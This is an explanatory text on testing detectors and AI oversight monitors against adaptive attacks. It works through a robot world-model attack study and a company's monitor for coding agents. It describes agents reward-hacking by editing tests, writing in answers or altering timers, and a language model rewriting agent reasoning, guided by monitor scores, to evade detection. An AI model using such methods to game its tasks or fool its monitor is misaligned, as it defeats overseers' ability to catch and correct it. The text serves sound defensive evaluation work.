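Very different success rates for similar attacks are another warning sign. For one of the thirteen defences, Tramèr and colleagues noticed that two versions of an attack, which normally give almost equal results, had succeeded 8.5% and 32% of the time. The rates differed because the original researchers' software left out a standard step.

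Software can make some of these checks automatically. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and Sotgiu, 2021) proposed six indicators that an attack has gone wrong and tested them on more than 15 models. The indicators apply to attacks that use a model's gradients, which measure how small changes to the input affect the output. But automatic attacks can't replace one designed for the particular defence. A leading automatic tool only partly succeeded against two defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke completely.

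### Measuring evasion and harm together

An attack can lose much of its usefulness when it evades a detector, as happened when StealthRL rewrote texts. Chen, Ji and Guo (2026), in *Attacking the Trusted Imagination*, found a similar tradeoff in robotics. They studied world models, which predict what a robot's cameras will see next so that other software can plan the robot's actions. Their attacker made small changes to the current camera image to corrupt the prediction. Their detector checked whether the predicted future looked like one the model would naturally produce.

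The attacker then optimised for both corruption and evasion, with increasing weight on evasion. Corruption is 0 when the attack doesn't change the model's prediction.

| Weight on evasion | Corruption of the prediction | Detector's AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.279 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.241 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.156 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.064 | 0.06 |

By the last AUROC measurement, the attack had lost more than three-quarters of its effect, so reporting that AUROC alone would wrongly suggest that the detector had failed completely. Chen and colleagues explain that a corrupted prediction is by definition one the model would not naturally make, which is what the detector looks for.

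Their conclusion that an attacker can evade detection only by giving up the corruption is too strong. At the setting in the third row, the detector usually rated the corrupted predictions as more natural than clean ones, although more than half of the corruption remained. The average corruption was 0.156, and the strictest version of one check elsewhere in the paper treats a prediction as untrustworthy above 0.1. The results also come from only four simulated tasks.

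Corrupting a robot's predictions does not always cause harm. Chen and colleagues found that a robot that kept correcting itself using its camera images succeeded 97.8% of the time without an attack and 96.6% with its predictions heavily corrupted. But when a robot chose its actions by comparing predictions, a small change to the camera image cut its success rate from 55% to 5% on the one task tested.

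For the coding monitor, the equivalent of harm is an altered run that still gets a high task score without doing the task. The company should report the share of runs that evade the monitor, the share in which the hack still works, and the share in which both happen.

### A complete report

For its adaptive test, the company takes 50 runs with working hacks. It has a language model rewrite the agent's code comments and reasoning up to 20 times per run, giving it the monitor's score after each attempt, and counts an evasion only if the hack still works. The monitor catches 14 of the 50 runs, and 13 when the company allows 40 attempts, so more attempts of the same kind would probably not change the result much.

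The company then changes the model behind its coding agents. The monitor stays the same but now flags 9 of 200 honest runs. The table lists all the results, with 95% intervals in the second column.

| Test | Result | What the company can claim |
|---|---|---|
| New honest runs, old agents | 1.4% flagged (0.6% to 2.9%) | False alarms were rare with the old agents |
| Scripted: edited tests | 97% caught (91% to 99%) | The monitor catches nearly all hacks made by this script |
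| Scripted: written-in answers | 91% caught (84% to 96%) | The monitor catches most hacks made by this script |
| Scripted: altered timer | 58% caught (48% to 68%) | The monitor has a known weakness on timers |
| Held-out source: 84 of 120 hacks | 70% caught (61% to 78%) | Detection carries over in part to one other dataset |
| Planted opportunities: 60 of 80 hacks | 75% caught (64% to 84%) | The monitor catches most unrequested hacks of the planted kinds |
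| One month of use, with an audit | 58% caught (28% to 92%) | The monitor misses some natural hacks, perhaps most of them |
| Rewriting with scores, 20 attempts | 28% caught (16% to 42%) | Recall is at most about this high against the best attacker with this access and budget |
| New honest runs, new agents | 4.5% flagged (2% to 8%) | The old threshold no longer gives 1% false alarms |

The adaptive test sets only an approximate upper limit on recall against an attacker with the same access and budget. This attack already reduces recall to the measured figure, and a better one could push it lower.

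The last row affects all the others. The company has to set a new threshold for the new agents, and a stricter one will lower recall. It can easily rescore the scripted and held-out cases because it still has the transcripts. The audit and the planted opportunities need new runs, since the new agents may hack in different ways. The company also has to restart the adaptive attack, because the attack learned from the monitor's scores under the old threshold.

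Changes to the monitor matter just as much, and the company may not hear of them if it rents the underlying model from a supplier. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Position* that suppliers often update language models without announcing it, so a tester may not know which version a result describes. One safeguard is to send the monitor the same few hundred saved transcripts every week. A shift in their scores shows that something has changed, though steady scores don't show that the monitor catches new kinds of hack.

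### The cost and relevance of adaptive tests

Adaptive tests take a lot of work. Tramèr and colleagues studied thirteen defences and designed an attack on each by hand. Such work is hard to reuse because an attack that defeats one defence may fail against the next. AI models may reduce this work. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that measures whether language models can break published defences without human help, a task that security researchers regularly do themselves. If a model can do this reliably, developers can test every new version of a detector, but attackers can use the same model.

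Adaptive tests also have no natural end. With images, researchers could limit an attacker to small changes to each pixel. Rando and colleagues point out that attacks on language models have no comparable limit, and that whether an attack has succeeded is often a matter of judgement. A tester can always imagine a more inventive attacker, so no adaptive test proves that a detector is secure. A tester can still have good reasons to stop. Tramèr and colleagues couldn't completely defeat one defence, but they were fairly confident in their result because their attack was simple and because extra steps and starting points lowered accuracy by only one more percentage point. A claim based on such a test covers only attacks of that kind that use a similar amount of computation.

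The most serious objection to adaptive tests is that they may exaggerate the danger from ordinary users. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which studies detectors of network intrusions, cites earlier researchers who knew of no concrete evidence that a real intruder had used gradients to evade detection. The paper argues that simple changes made without knowledge of the detector are far more practical. The lack of known cases is limited evidence, since an intrusion that evaded detection might never be discovered. But most students who submit an AI essay probably haven't trained a model to rewrite it, and a university that planned only for those who had would misjudge most of its cases.

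How much the adaptive result matters depends on how many cases come from adaptive opponents. If they account for a share s of the company's hacks, overall recall is

R = (1 − s) × R_natural + s × R_adaptive.

Given recall of 58% in the audit and 28% in the adaptive test, overall recall is 56.5% if 5% of cases are adaptive and 43% if half are. When few cases are adaptive, an operator who mainly wants to know how many cases the detector misses would find a better audit more useful than a stronger attack in the adaptive test. This may not hold if those few cases cause most of the damage, as they might in fraud or sabotage, or if one person can share a working method with everyone else.

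Adaptive tests can also be worthwhile when nobody intends to evade the detector. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million random trials would have only a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, whereas a deliberate search might find it. Reinforcement learning can find such failures too. A company that trains its agents on the monitor's verdicts should therefore run an adaptive test first, even if none of its users would try to cheat. If it uses the monitor only to review finished runs and gives its agents no feedback, it can reasonably start with local clean data and audits.
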